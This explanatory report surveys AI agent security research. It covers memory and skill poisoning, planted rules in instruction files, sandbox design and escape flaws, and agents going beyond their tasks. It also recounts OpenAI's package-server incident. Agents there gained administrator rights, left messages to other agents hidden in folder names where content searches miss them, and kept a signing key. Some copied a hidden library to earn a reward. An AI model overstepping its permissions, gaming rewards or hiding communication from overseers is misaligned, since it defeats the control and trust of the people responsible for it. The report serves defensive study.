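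Reviewing a skill's files is not enough if the skill sends the agent elsewhere for instructions. In June 2026, researchers at Air Security published a skill that referred to a documentation page they controlled. After the skill passed review, they changed the page but not the skill's files, and gained control of more than 26,000 agents. Every scanner they tried rated the skill clean.

### Getting planted text into memory

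Li and colleagues searched the 12 agents for routes by which text could move from one source to another with higher priority or wider reach, and found 1,761 candidates. To test a route, they planted a harmless instruction, such as to include a greeting in the reply, and ran the agent. They then removed the original instruction and restarted the agent on an unrelated task.

With GPT-5.5, the copied instruction reached the second session on 1,315 routes (75%), and the agent followed it on 1,034 (59%). The totals for GPT-5.4 mini were almost the same. These percentages don't measure how often real attacks would succeed, because some routes began in a project's own files rather than in outside material, and the instruction asked for a greeting, which a model has little reason to refuse.

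The results varied more between agents. With GPT-5.5, the share of routes on which the agent followed the instruction ranged from 39% in Aider to 78% in Cline. The share also varied by model. In Claude Code, it was 96% with GPT-5.4 mini and 61% with Claude Opus 4.6. A low share doesn't necessarily mean that the model resisted. Li and colleagues explain that some sources can hold only a few words, and that agents load others only when a particular feature is on.

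In *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026) ran 406 tasks on OpenClaw and two related systems, using the real agent software with fake credentials. Sixty of the tasks tested harmful changes to saved state. The agent might save instructions from an outsider's document or sensitive data from ordinary work, a skill might write directly to memory, or something might alter the agent's settings. The researchers then restarted the agent and checked whether the change had survived and whether it affected a new conversation.

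| Model | OpenClaw | NemoClaw | SeClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 78.3% | 80.0% | 41.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.7% | 71.7% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 60.0% | 56.7% | 61.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53.3% | 40.0% | 61.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.0% | 18.3% | 31.7% |
| Average | 55.7% | 53.3% | 45.3% |

The percentages are attack success rates, and they seem to include cases where the change survived but had no effect on the next conversation. On NemoClaw, 18.3% of attacks against Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded, but the model lost only 0.07 of a possible 1 point on the security score, which gives most weight to changed behaviour. If every success had been complete, it would have lost 0.18.

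NemoClaw runs the agent's tools under a separate account from its central program, but this made little difference. SeClaw has many more defences and helped the two GPT models a great deal, but Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse on it. Niu and colleagues attribute the Gemini result to the way SeClaw sends messages. OpenClaw lets the model write messages freely, and Gemini tended to leave credentials out. SeClaw gives the model a form with required fields, which Gemini filled in with the real credentials.

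Gadgil and colleagues had much less success getting outside text into memory. In early trials with Claude Code and Codex, they could not reliably make the agents overwrite their own memory files, and they suggest these agents treat such files as more privileged. This doesn't contradict the OpenClaw results, because the agents and models were different, and Niu and colleagues included skills that write to memory without the model deciding anything.

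Pirch and colleagues tested that last route on four agents, using the model Qwen3.5. A script inside a skill overwrote the agent's memory on OpenClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw. The test did not apply to the fourth agent, IronClaw. They counted an attack as successful if it worked once in three attempts, so the result shows that the route exists but not how reliable it is.

When Pirch and colleagues repeated the test on OpenClaw with other models, the attack worked with two versions of Gemini 2.5 and failed with GPT-5.5. OpenClaw's protection was the same each time, so a user who switched from GPT-5.5 to another model could become vulnerable. The researchers did not adapt their prompts to GPT-5.5 in this test, because of the cost, and a more persistent attacker might have succeeded.

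### What agents do with a planted rule

For their main experiments, Gadgil and colleagues put the harmful text directly in the files and measured the effects. This could correspond to a user copying somebody else's instruction file from a forum, which people often do. They built a workspace for a fictional software engineer and planted one of three rules. One told the agent to add code that exposed the user's private login key, another to install an outdated package with known security flaws, and the third to recommend a particular credit card.

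They then gave the agent an ordinary task, such as writing a search algorithm or advising on household spending. In a longer version, the agent did one of these tasks, then an unrelated one, then another like the first, each in a new session. The table shows how often the agent followed the rule in a single session and how often the rule was still in the files after the longer version, with ten trials of each.

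| Model | Login key: followed | Login key: kept | Package: followed | Package: kept | Card: followed | Card: kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 10% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 100% | 90% | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 40% | 50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 20% | 80% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Neither company's stronger model ever exposed the key, but both usually installed the flawed package. The request looked like normal project setup, and the models seldom checked whether the specified version was safe. In the one trial where Opus 4.7 refused, it had recognised the version as vulnerable. The credit card rule resembled a preference a user might really have, which may be why GPT-5.5 always followed it. Opus 4.7 pointed out that the rule contradicted another one in the workspace against favouring brands.

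GPT-5.2's zero for the package is misleading, because the model accepted the rule but didn't install the package itself. In one case it failed to recognise the rule as malicious, told the user to install the package, and moved the rule into AGENTS.md, which the agent loads automatically in later sessions.

Ten trials are too few for precise comparisons. An agent that follows a rule a quarter of the time has about a 6% chance of never following it in ten trials. Haiku 4.5 exposed the key in 80% of the single sessions but 60% of the first sessions of the longer version, although the set-up was the same. Each rule was also in a different file, so the results don't show which kind of rule is most dangerous.

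In the longer version, Haiku 4.5 exposed the key in 60% of first sessions and 100% of last ones. By the last session, the project contained code from the first that exposed the key, and Haiku seemed to treat it as the project's normal style. Deleting the rule from the instruction file would have left that code in place. With the package, Haiku's rate fell from 80% to 10%, but only because the package was already installed.

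A model that refuses to follow a rule may still leave it for the next session. Opus 4.7 identified the credit card rule as a probable attack, ignored it and asked the user whether to delete it. Both GPT models usually replaced the login key rule with a security rule. Asking seems better when the agent might be wrong, since the user may have written the rule. But the rule remains until the user answers, and Gadgil and colleagues note that someone close to a usage limit might switch to a weaker model that follows it.

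When the researchers used two different rules, their order affected whether the models installed the package. Opus 4.7 installed it in 70% of trials when the package rule came first, and in none when it came after the login key rule. GPT-5.5 went from 50% to none. An obvious attack may have made both models more suspicious of what they read next. If so, an attacker would do better with a single plausible rule.

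### Mistakes and secrets that agents save

An agent can do similar damage with its own notes. Suppose the research group's agent sees several readings below zero in July, correctly concludes that a sensor is broken, and saves a rule to reject negative temperatures. In January, the agent would follow that rule and discard good data.

Secrets can get into memory in the same ordinary way. If a user gives an agent a password to finish a job, the agent may include it in its notes on how to do the job. In a later session, the agent can then repeat the password in a message or report to someone who shouldn't have it. Some of Niu and colleagues' tasks involve sensitive data saved during legitimate work, but their overall rates combine these tasks with the deliberate attacks. How often agents save secrets or mistaken rules in everyday use is still unknown.

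Instructing an agent to save more makes such mistakes more likely. The test workspace in *Bad Memory* included a file with instructions to record, without asking first, anything that might be useful in a future session. The stated reason was that an unnecessary note wastes seconds, while a lost fact does more harm over time. This is reasonable for a preference about code style, but much less so for a password or a rule about which measurements to discard.

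### Which defences worked

SeClaw, the only defence in these studies designed specifically for memory, checks memory for tampering and can restore an earlier copy. On the attack tasks these features were meant to stop, the average success rate fell by only about one percentage point. A likely reason is that a planted preference looks like a real one, and restoring an earlier copy helps only after something has identified the new entry as bad.

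SeClaw's average was still ten points better than OpenClaw's, but its memory protection can't explain this. SeClaw supports fewer settings, which gives users less flexibility but made six of the attacks on settings impossible. Those six were among 60 tasks in total, so they alone could account for the ten-point improvement.

NemoClaw's sandbox stopped Pirch and colleagues from overwriting the agent's code, but their skill could still change the agent's memory, which has to stay writable for the agent to learn.

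Other proposals are more promising but have less evidence behind them. Gadgil and colleagues recommend that users review any change to an instruction file. This should work reasonably well for a file that changes once a month, but it would work badly for daily notes because people approve prompts so readily. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* suggests tying a user's approval to the exact contents of a skill, so that any change needs new approval. That would stop an author from quietly rewriting the skill, but not from changing an outside page that the agent reads as part of the skill.

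For daily notes, Gadgil and colleagues suggest separating facts from rules, so that an agent can learn from a note which package a project uses, but the note cannot override a safety rule. A model may ignore that separation because it receives both as text. The software around the model could enforce part of it by requiring approval to install a package, whether the idea came from the user or a note. The research group's cleaning program could likewise set aside rejected temperatures instead of deleting them, so that the group could recover January's data once somebody noticed the mistake.

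## What file sandboxes stop and what they miss

Every limit on where an agent can write involves a compromise like the one in NemoClaw, whose sandbox protected the agent's code but not its memory. The limit can block writes to places the agent doesn't need to change, but the agent still has to write somewhere, and other programs may act on what it writes.

### Three ways to confine writes

Developers can put the limit in the agent's own tools, in the operating system, or around the whole agent by running it in a container or virtual machine.

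| Where the limit is | What it covers | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's tools | Each request to a tool, before the tool acts | Programs that the tool starts, and any tool without the check | Developers have to maintain the check in every tool |
| The operating system | Every write by the confined process and the programs it starts | Tools and helper programs that run outside the sandbox | Some ordinary commands fail and need exceptions |
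| A container or virtual machine | Everything that runs inside it | Programs outside it that open shared folders | Setup, start-up time and memory |

A file-writing tool receives a path (the text that gives a file's location) from the model. Path containment means checking that this location is inside the workspace. Checking only how the path begins isn't enough, because the path can include steps back up to a parent folder, or a folder in the workspace can be a symbolic link, which redirects somewhere else. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* therefore recommends following any links before checking the path.

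These checks work on any operating system, and the tool can explain a refusal or ask the user. But the agent's software can only inspect a command before running it and can't see or control what the resulting process does, according to NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*. It might approve a project's tests without knowing that one of them writes to the user's home folder. Pirch and colleagues also found that all four OpenClaw-style agents they studied check file access at the same privilege level as they process input. An attacker who took over the input-processing code could therefore probably bypass the file checks too.

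Operating-system rules cover the confined process and every process it starts. macOS has Seatbelt built in, and Linux sandboxes commonly use a program called bubblewrap. Either would stop the test from writing to the home folder, whichever program attempted the write. However, the operating system applies its rules by location, so it treats a bug fix and a harmful build script in the same folder alike.

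The main drawback of file sandboxes is that they also block legitimate work. Cursor developers Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland report in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* that even basic build and test steps often need unexpected permissions. Their agent kept retrying blocked commands unchanged until they rewrote the error messages to include the restriction responsible.

Users can exempt a tool that doesn't work in the sandbox, but this may undo much of the protection. Anthropic warns that if an exempt tool acts on a file in the workspace, Claude can write that file and then run it outside the sandbox.

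A container or virtual machine can hold the whole agent, including its file tools and hooks, and normally gives it access only to the host machine's folders that someone has chosen to share. A container uses the host's kernel, the core of its operating system, while a virtual machine has its own. Code can sometimes break out of a container directly through a flaw in the kernel or the container software.

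Developers disagree about whether virtual machines are worth the overhead. Betts and colleagues rejected them for Cursor on macOS because they started too slowly and used too much memory, and rejected containers because they would run only Linux programs. NVIDIA recommends virtual machines and says their overhead is often modest compared with that of calling the model. Both positions are reasonable, because a developer building a Mac application needs Mac programs, and a slow start hardly matters for an agent that works unattended for an hour.

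Anthropic chose a virtual machine for Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work, because it didn't expect typical users to be able to judge shell commands. At first the agent ran entirely inside the virtual machine, so the product was unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the software that directs the agent outside and kept code execution inside. Customers' security software also couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine, so administrators have to rely on logs exported afterwards.

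Even a virtual machine doesn't control what happens to a shared folder. If the research group ran its agent in one and shared the results folder, the nightly job would load the results file as before. Cowork can share a folder as read-only, which would prevent this, but the agent would then have to deliver its results some other way. The code-running feature on claude.ai avoids sharing folders by using a temporary container on Anthropic's servers. The container's files don't carry over to another session, but the agent also can't work directly on the user's files.

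### What the main coding agents do by default

The table summarises the limits on shell commands in five products, according to their developers. The sources are Anthropic, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing*, Gemini CLI's documentation and Zed, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent.

| Product | Is the sandbox on? | Where commands can write | Network access |
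|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Off until the user or an administrator turns it on | The project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds | Each new site needs approval |
| Codex | On | The project folder and temporary folders | Off |
| Cursor | Commands run in it automatically unless the user prefers to approve each one | The workspace, except for protected files | Off |
| Gemini CLI | The user turns it on | On macOS, the project folder | On macOS, allowed |
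| Zed | On | The project folders, except for Git's own records | Off until the user grants a request |

Products differ in what their sandboxes cover when turned on. Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands but not the tools Claude uses to edit files, which follow separate permission rules. Hooks also run outside the sandbox. To isolate all three together, the user has to run the whole program in a container, a virtual machine or a separate sandbox package that Anthropic publishes.

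The products also respond differently when the sandbox can't run or can't enforce its policy. If a required component is missing, or if the user is on Windows without its Linux subsystem, Claude Code by default runs commands with no sandbox. Administrators can make it refuse to start instead. According to OpenAI's *Permissions*, Codex on macOS refuses to run a command if the sandbox cannot enforce the chosen policy. Refusing is safer for unattended work, because nobody is there to notice that the protection is missing.

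Most of these products also protect some files inside the folders they leave writable. Claude Code's sandbox blocks changes to its own settings and skills, the editor's settings, and the Git files that can specify commands to run. Cursor's list of protected files, as published by Betts and colleagues, is similar but leaves the rules and skills folders writable, so a sandboxed command could still change guidance for later sessions. Zed doesn't let its agent even request access to Git metadata, because a hook written there would run outside the sandbox.

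OpenAI accepts that its sandbox cannot control how other programs use a file. The company tells users to treat changes to scripts, build steps, startup files and shared folders as sensitive because later tools or users may run them "outside the original sandbox context".

### The missing check in Eclipse Theia

Eclipse Theia is an open-source framework for building code editors, including ones that run on a server while the user works in a browser. Its Agent Mode lets a model change files without asking the user to confirm each change. On 24 July 2026, zenniskayy reported in *[Eclipse Theia] Remote Code Execution via AI Agent-Mode workspace-escape file write* that the model could also make these changes outside the workspace.

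Theia's developers had already written a strict version of the code that turned a model's path into a file location, which rejected attempts to leave the workspace. But five file-change tools used a basic version without that check. The code that wrote or deleted the file had no check either, so nothing blocked paths that led outside the workspace.

An agent could therefore change any file that the account running Theia's server could change. If it altered that account's shell startup file, the commands in the file would run when somebody next opened Theia's terminal. As in the virtual-environment and editor-task findings, the agent wrote the commands and another program, here the shell, ran them. A harmless demonstration confirmed each step. Its commands ran with full administrator rights because the test container used an administrator account, so a server running under a more limited account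 would be less exposed.

To test whether a model would make such a write, zenniskayy gave three models the file-writing tool and a project description containing a planted instruction. A test script passed each model's requests to Theia's compiled file-writing code.

| Model | What happened |
|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Super | Asked to write outside the workspace, and the write succeeded |
| MiniMax M3 | Asked to write a file inside the workspace |
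| Gemma 4 31B | Produced an error when it tried to use tools |

These results don't show that one model is unsafe and the other two are safe. Gemma's error was unrelated to security and might disappear with a different configuration. MiniMax may have recognised the attack or misunderstood the instruction. One outcome per model also doesn't show how any of them would behave on a second attempt.

A security control has to reject a forbidden path every time, but a model's refusal is only probabilistic, as Fogel pointed out about Codex. Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 in a prompt-injection benchmark succeeded about 0.1% of the time with a single attempt, but about 5–6% of the time when attackers had 100 attempts and could adapt. That is a strong result for a model, but repeated attempts should not make a containment check more likely to fail.

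A model may also have no reason to refuse a harmful instruction. In an internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher persuaded an employee to give Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work but included an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. The instruction came from the user, so it didn't look like an injection. Limits on which files the agent could read and which sites it could contact would have blocked this whoever wrote the prompt.

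Theia's developers fixed the flaw in version 1.75.0. OSV's *CVE-2026-82217* (2026), published on 31 August, lists every earlier version back to 1.73.0 as affected and gives a severity of 8.8 out of 10. An attack worked only if the user had trusted the workspace and turned on the AI features, and the agent had read hostile text. These conditions are normal for anyone using Agent Mode on a project with outside contributors.

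Zenniskayy recommended that every tool use the strict path code and that Theia check the location again immediately before writing. The second check would matter most in the long run, because it would still stop the write if a developer eventually added a sixth tool and forgot the first check.

### When the sandbox had the wrong boundary

Operating-system enforcement would have stopped the Theia writes, provided the sandbox covered the process making them and had the right boundary. Codex and Claude Code have each had a flaw in which the operating system enforced its rules correctly, but the rules were wrong.

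NVD's *CVE-2025-59532* explains that versions 0.2.0 to 0.38.0 of Codex's command-line program could let the model influence the sandbox's boundary. When a model asks to run a command, it can specify which folder to run it in. These versions could treat that folder as the sandbox's writable folder, even if it was outside the project. A command could then change any files there that the user could change, which could lead to code execution. The sandbox still blocked network access.

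OpenAI fixed the flaw in version 0.39.0, in September 2025, by basing the sandbox boundary on the folder where the user started the session. Users of the Codex editor extension needed version 0.4.12. The flaw had a severity score of 8.6 out of 10.

Claude Code's Linux sandbox left the project's settings folder writable and marked individual files inside it as read-only. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026), versions before 2.1.2 did not protect the main settings file if it was missing when the session began. Code inside the sandbox could create the file and add hooks, which would run outside the sandbox with the user's rights when the user restarted Claude Code. Projects that already had the file were protected, so a developer who tested the sandbox on one of them would not have found the flaw.

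Anthropic's sandbox now puts an empty, read-only placeholder wherever a protected file is missing and removes it after the command finishes. If something kills the session before the cleanup, the empty file stays behind, and Claude Code can't save settings there until the user deletes it.

The separate sandbox package, which can confine the whole of Claude Code, protects files created during a session less well on Linux than on macOS, even with the same settings. On macOS it checks protected locations each time a program tries to write, but on Linux it lists them only once, at launch. Anthropic says this list reliably covers the top level of the project but not anything the session creates later, such as a newly downloaded repository. It advises users to review whatever an unattended session created.

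### Denylists and allowlists

Most of the sandboxes described here combine an allowlist of folders where an agent can write with a denylist of files inside those folders that it must not change. As with pickle loaders, the allowlist is more reliable.

Two denylists caused trouble in Google's Antigravity. The one in its write tools missed the tasks file, and its macOS sandbox allowed everything except particular operations. Cohen and colleagues argue that such a sandbox has to anticipate every local service, every way of starting a program and every odd interaction in macOS. Apple can add more of these at any time. An agent makes omissions easier to find because it can try something, read the error and try something else.

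Cursor's experience suggests that even a careful list can miss dangerous files. The list that Betts and colleagues published covered editor settings, Git's settings and hooks, and Cursor's own configuration, but it missed the three kinds of file that Pillar's researchers used to get past Cursor's sandbox. Claude Code's list now includes files that would turn the project folder itself into an unusual kind of Git repository. This addition is sensible, but it also shows how far a list has to grow to keep up with a single program's rules.

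Lisichkin (2026), in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes Day 7*, considers adding the tasks file to Antigravity's denylist, the obvious fix. This would stop the reported attack, but probably not one that uses a different settings file that can run a command. An allowlist of the few paths an agent needs would be "strictly better", though harder to maintain and likely to break real work in its first week.

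Lisichkin's main argument is that even an allowlist wouldn't solve the problem, because it controls only what the agent writes, not whether another program trusts the result. Lisichkin therefore prefers changing the editor to changing the list.

This is convincing for coding agents, because a useful allowlist for one has to include source code, tests and build scripts, all of which somebody will run. An agent with a narrower job can have a much shorter list. The research group's agent needs to write only one results file, so the group could forbid all other writes without losing anything. That file could still run code if the nightly job loaded it as a pickle, but the group would only have to check the programs that open it, which is far easier than checking every program that might open something in the workspace.

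NVIDIA is stricter about settings than most products are. It recommends that agents never be able to change the configuration of agent software, including hooks and skills, wherever the files are and even if the user approves. Users would have to edit these files by hand. This removes the risk of a user approving a harmful hook without reading it, and the inconvenience seems tolerable for files that rarely change. But the rule depends on recognising which files count as configuration, and the Python program in a virtual environment doesn't look like a configuration file.

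### Fewer prompts

The published measurements of sandboxing mostly cover how often agents interrupt their users. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. Betts and colleagues report that sandboxed agents in Cursor stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones, and that about a third of requests on supported platforms run in the sandbox. The two reductions aren't comparable, because agents can stop for reasons other than permission prompts, and the companies' users and baselines differ.

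Neither figure measures how many harmful writes a sandbox prevents. The closest evidence is the comparison by Niu and colleagues, in which NemoClaw did little better than OpenClaw against attacks on saved state. But those attacks targeted memory and settings, some of which an agent must be able to change. The sandbox's advantage would probably be much larger in a test of writes to the user's home folder.

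Fewer prompts could indirectly improve security if people read the remaining ones more carefully. This is plausible, given how readily Claude Code's users approved prompts when there were many. Anthropic also found that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users but interrupt the agent more. They seem to watch for signs of trouble instead of judging each step. Watching for trouble works less well against a harmful settings file, because nothing may look wrong until another program opens it.

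Fewer prompts also mean fewer chances to review changes to project files. In one of Claude Code's two sandbox modes, most sandboxed shell commands run without approval. According to Anthropic, these include commands that change files in the project, even when the user has chosen the manual setting, under which Claude's editing tools would ask first. The sandbox's much stronger barrier around the home folder usually makes up for this, since people approve nearly every prompt anyway. Users who do read the prompts can choose the other mode, which keeps them and enforces the same limits.

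## When no attacker is involved

Most of the failures described so far begin with somebody planting an instruction or a file. But agents also leave dangerous artifacts when everyone involved means well, either by accident or by pursuing their task in ways nobody authorised.

When an agent exceeds its authority, it intends the effect of what it writes. If the research group's nightly job kept failing because it lacked permission to open the results file, the agent might change the job's settings to run it under an account with more privileges. The group would get the charts it asked for, but also a scheduled job with rights that nobody had approved.

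The distinction affects which safeguards work. A warning that other programs load files from a folder might prevent an accident, but is less likely to stop an agent that treats a restriction as an obstacle. Anthropic reports that earlier versions of its model Claude Mythos Preview occasionally tried to get around restrictions even after software such as Claude Code had warned them not to. But a changed file looks the same in either case, and most of the studies below record what agents did without establishing why.

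### Leftovers from routine work

In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents routine tasks, such as writing a function, testing one or moving one to another file, and recorded changes that the tasks did not require. The highest rate they reported for unnecessary changes to the computing environment, such as installing packages or altering system settings, was 53%. The rate was at most 10% in tasks that only involved writing code.

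Agents also left files that nobody had requested. In the code-writing tasks, the open-source agent OpenHands did this in 10.3% of cases with a Qwen model, and Claude Code did it in 4.7% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Smolagents, also open source, never did it with any of three models.

The models in this study date from 2025. Its count of unrequested files excludes caches, which is reasonable for judging whether an agent kept to its task, because running almost any program creates some. But other programs load caches without anyone inspecting them, so the count omits some of the riskiest artifacts. Many of the environment changes, however, may have been harmless, since installing an unnecessary package counts as one. The researchers also relied on a language model to identify these changes from the agents' logs.

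An agent can also change files without knowing it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes 11 tasks in which a routine command had hidden side effects, such as overwriting settings or deleting source code. On an ordinary file system, none of the agents reliably prevented the damage. When Codex ran into its sandbox's restrictions, it asked the user for permission to run the command outside the sandbox. The request showed only the command, not its hidden effects, so the user would have had little reason to refuse.

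Whatever an agent leaves behind becomes part of the next agent's starting point. *SWE-Residual* (2026) measures how this affects the quality of later work. In the benchmark, an agent takes over from a predecessor that declared its work complete even though the work failed the tests. The second agent inherits the changed code, new files, installed software and configuration, but no information about the earlier attempt. The benchmark compares its success with that of the same agent starting from a clean copy. It does not measure whether the leftovers cause code to run with extra rights.

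### How often agents exceed their task

Few researchers have measured how often agents go beyond what a user asked for. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a survey published in July 2026, listed only one paper on the subject.

In that paper, *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran four coding agents on 500 harmless tasks. They counted the runs in which an agent changed something, or read sensitive data, outside what the request allowed. The average across all combinations of agent and model was 10.8%. Three of the models ran in all four agents:

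| Agent | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Codex | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

The same Claude model exceeded its task 25 times as often in Claude Code as in OpenHands, which asks the user before continuing. The other three agents had more permissive settings. Asking doesn't seem to have reduced the work done. OpenHands completed 74.8% of its tasks and Claude Code 69.9%, although the OpenHands results leave out runs that timed out.

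These rates don't reflect everyday use, because Qu and colleagues kept only tasks in which a careless agent would overstep more than a careful one. They also counted deletions and reading secrets as well as writes. Unrequested configuration changes were among the most common problems in the three permissive agents. A person rechecked 50 runs and found that about a quarter of those the automatic judge had flagged were false alarms. All of the false alarms came from one common category, so the overall rates are probably somewhat too high.

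*SNARE* (2026) reports a higher average of 19.51% across 10,000 runs. Its scenarios were also harmless requests, but its developers designed them to bring out this behaviour.

Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, tried to make their test more realistic by continuing 100 real coding sessions from partway through. Another model played the user and supplied the results of commands. The three recent models they tested averaged between 1.38 and 1.53 for overeagerness on a scale from 1 to 10, and about seven in ten sessions received the lowest score.

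These averages combine very different rates. The behaviour that Lim and Neo were looking for appeared in 1% to 94% of sessions, depending on the scenario and model. When an agent's own credentials failed and a colleague's were in a nearby file, the agent used the colleague's in only 1% to 6% of sessions.

Another scenario required the agent to edit a file that turned out to be write-protected. An overeager agent would remove the protection or find another way to make the change. GPT-5.6 Terra did this most often. Lim and Neo then added a rule against it to CLAUDE.md, the instruction file, and both GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped. Kimi K3 still did it in some sessions. A written rule is therefore worth having, but it can't replace a limit that the operating system enforces. The protected file existed only in the simulated results, so the test doesn't show how many of these attempts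 would have worked on a real machine.

Qu and colleagues also found that stating an agent's limits in the prompt can help keep it within its task. On 76 hand-picked tasks, Claude Code running GLM-4.6 exceeded its task in 17.1% of runs when the prompt did not say what it was allowed to do, and in none when the prompt did. Across a wider range of tasks, the difference was only 2.6 percentage points.

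AI companies can also monitor real use, most of which outside researchers can't see. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview says earlier versions of the model edited files they lacked permission to edit. Automated monitoring of the company's internal use detected attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions (individual model responses). The rate per task would be higher, because a long task involves many completions. These attempts were most common when the model lacked the access it needed, or when a bug or outage kept it from finishing. According to Anthropic, the later Mythos 5 still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals.

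Lim and Neo cite an example from OpenAI in which a user asked GPT-5.6 Sol only to keep a job alive. When the job stalled, the model copied access tokens to a remote machine so it could restart the job there. Unless someone removes such tokens, they may remain after the job ends, and another program or person could use them.

There is much less evidence about the artifacts themselves. These studies count what agents did, not how often another program later ran something the agents had left behind. The study by Do and colleagues would presumably count a forgotten scheduled job as an environment change, but it has no separate category for such jobs. Most of what is known about later effects comes from individual cases.

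### What agents left on OpenAI's package server

The most detailed case is from OpenAI, which trains and tests agents in sandboxes, many of them without internet access. The agents still needed to install software, so OpenAI gave them access to a shared package server running JFrog's Artifactory. In July 2026, agents taking a cybersecurity test used this server to reach the internet, and some of them broke into Hugging Face. Agents also left artifacts on the server before and after this incident, according to OpenAI's technical report on it.

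| Date in 2026 | Artifact | What acted on it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 May | A file written during a failed attempt to reach the internet | Nothing known | None known |
| From 12 May | Notes | Other agents | Agents exchanged requests, techniques and credentials |
| 26 June to 4 July | Server plugins | The package server | Agents could run commands with the server's rights |
| From 9 July | A substituted container image in the cache | Nothing known | None known |
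| 13 July | A software package in the cache | The package server | Code ran on the server, and agents obtained a signing key |
| 19 July | Key material left by earlier agents | Agents using a different model | Agents regained administrator access |

The file from 8 May came from an agent's unauthorised attempt to complete a task during training. The agent had to complete a spreadsheet using documents on Google Drive, which it could not reach, so it tried to make the package server contact the internet on its behalf. The attempt failed but left the file on the server. According to OpenAI's timeline, the first known case of an agent writing an arbitrary file there was earlier, on 20 April.

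Four days later, another agent needed a protein database file it could not access. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have the file, and left a note on the server asking for it. Other agents soon found notes like this and added their own. The agents could leave notes without exploiting a vulnerability because OpenAI had given them shared credentials for the server so that they could install packages.

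On 26 June, agents exploited a flaw in Artifactory to get administrator rights. They then installed plugins, which are scripts that extend what the server can do. The first confirmed plugin execution was on 29 June. The plugins let agents run commands under the server's account. An agent's sandbox did not limit those commands, because the server ran them. OpenAI describes the resulting control as persistent.

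OpenAI had earlier opportunities to notice. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the notes. A security alert on 27 June led responders to the evaluation, but the on-call staff advised them that they didn't need to stop it. The agents' activity made the server unavailable on 4 July. The next day, responders found the plugins and an unauthorised account and took the server offline. They later brought a rebuilt server online without the shared credentials and with the vulnerable functions blocked.

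The rebuild erased the notes, but by 8 July agents had started leaving messages again. They put them in folder names, where a search of file contents would have missed them. OpenAI points out that these agents had been trained while the earlier notes were available. It thinks this training had reinforced such improvised communication and probably made the idea more obvious to them. If so, deleting the notes could not have undone that effect.

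### The image, the package and the key

The substituted container image was a case of cache poisoning. An agent taking the cybersecurity test had to break into a target container. Starting on 9 July, it used a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory to store an image it controlled under the name of a trusted one. If OpenAI's systems had created or restarted the target from that image, the agent could have run any command there and completed its task. OpenAI confirmed that the substitution worked but found no evidence that any other workload had downloaded or run the image. The first three links were therefore almost complete, but the trigger apparently never occurred.

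On 13 July, a stored artifact led to code execution. Agents got the server to cache a software package, and Artifactory deserialized parts of it before checking that they were safe. As can happen with a pickle file, the agents' code ran during deserialization. It ran on the server and obtained the key that Artifactory used to sign administrator credentials.

Six days later, agents using a different model found key material and code for using it, which earlier agents had left in parts of the cache that anyone could read without logging in. The new agents used the key material to create an administrator credential, which Artifactory accepted. OpenAI notes that they did not need to keep a program running on the server, because they could create new credentials whenever they wanted. Persistence depended on the key, which was ordinary data. Scanning the cache for malicious programs might have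 found the code, but removing it would have achieved little while the key was still valid.

The agents also gained access to other parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. On 20 July responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas used for notes. They began rebuilding the affected systems, blocked the research sandboxes from using Artifactory and later removed it from that environment. OpenAI now requires high-risk code written by models to run in virtual machines with separate network limits. It also reported the flaws to JFrog and helped test the patches.

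Most of this account comes from OpenAI alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff members of the evaluation group and one from Redwood Research, mainly covered 7 to 13 July and the attack on Hugging Face. It did not cover the earlier training incidents or the later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure, and the investigators did not check the claims in OpenAI's report. They did independently examine the notes from July. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and creating the folders required only the minimal permissions needed to install packages.

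### A permissions file and a timestamp

OpenAI's review of its training records found a case with much lower stakes. An agent had to publish a post with a specified last-updated time on a social media site running on its own machine, but the site gave it no way to set the time. The agent explored the machine and discovered that its browser had full administrator rights. It used those rights to overwrite a system file that determines who can act as an administrator, gave itself that power and changed the time.

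The training system rewarded the agent for completing the task. On an ordinary computer, the altered permissions file could have mattered much more than the post, because the agent would have kept its new rights after finishing, and anyone who later manipulated the agent could have used them too. OpenAI reports no later use of these rights.

In another training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a flaw that let it write files into the environment where the original was stored. It gained access to the library, copied it into its answer and received a reward.

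### Why the agents did this

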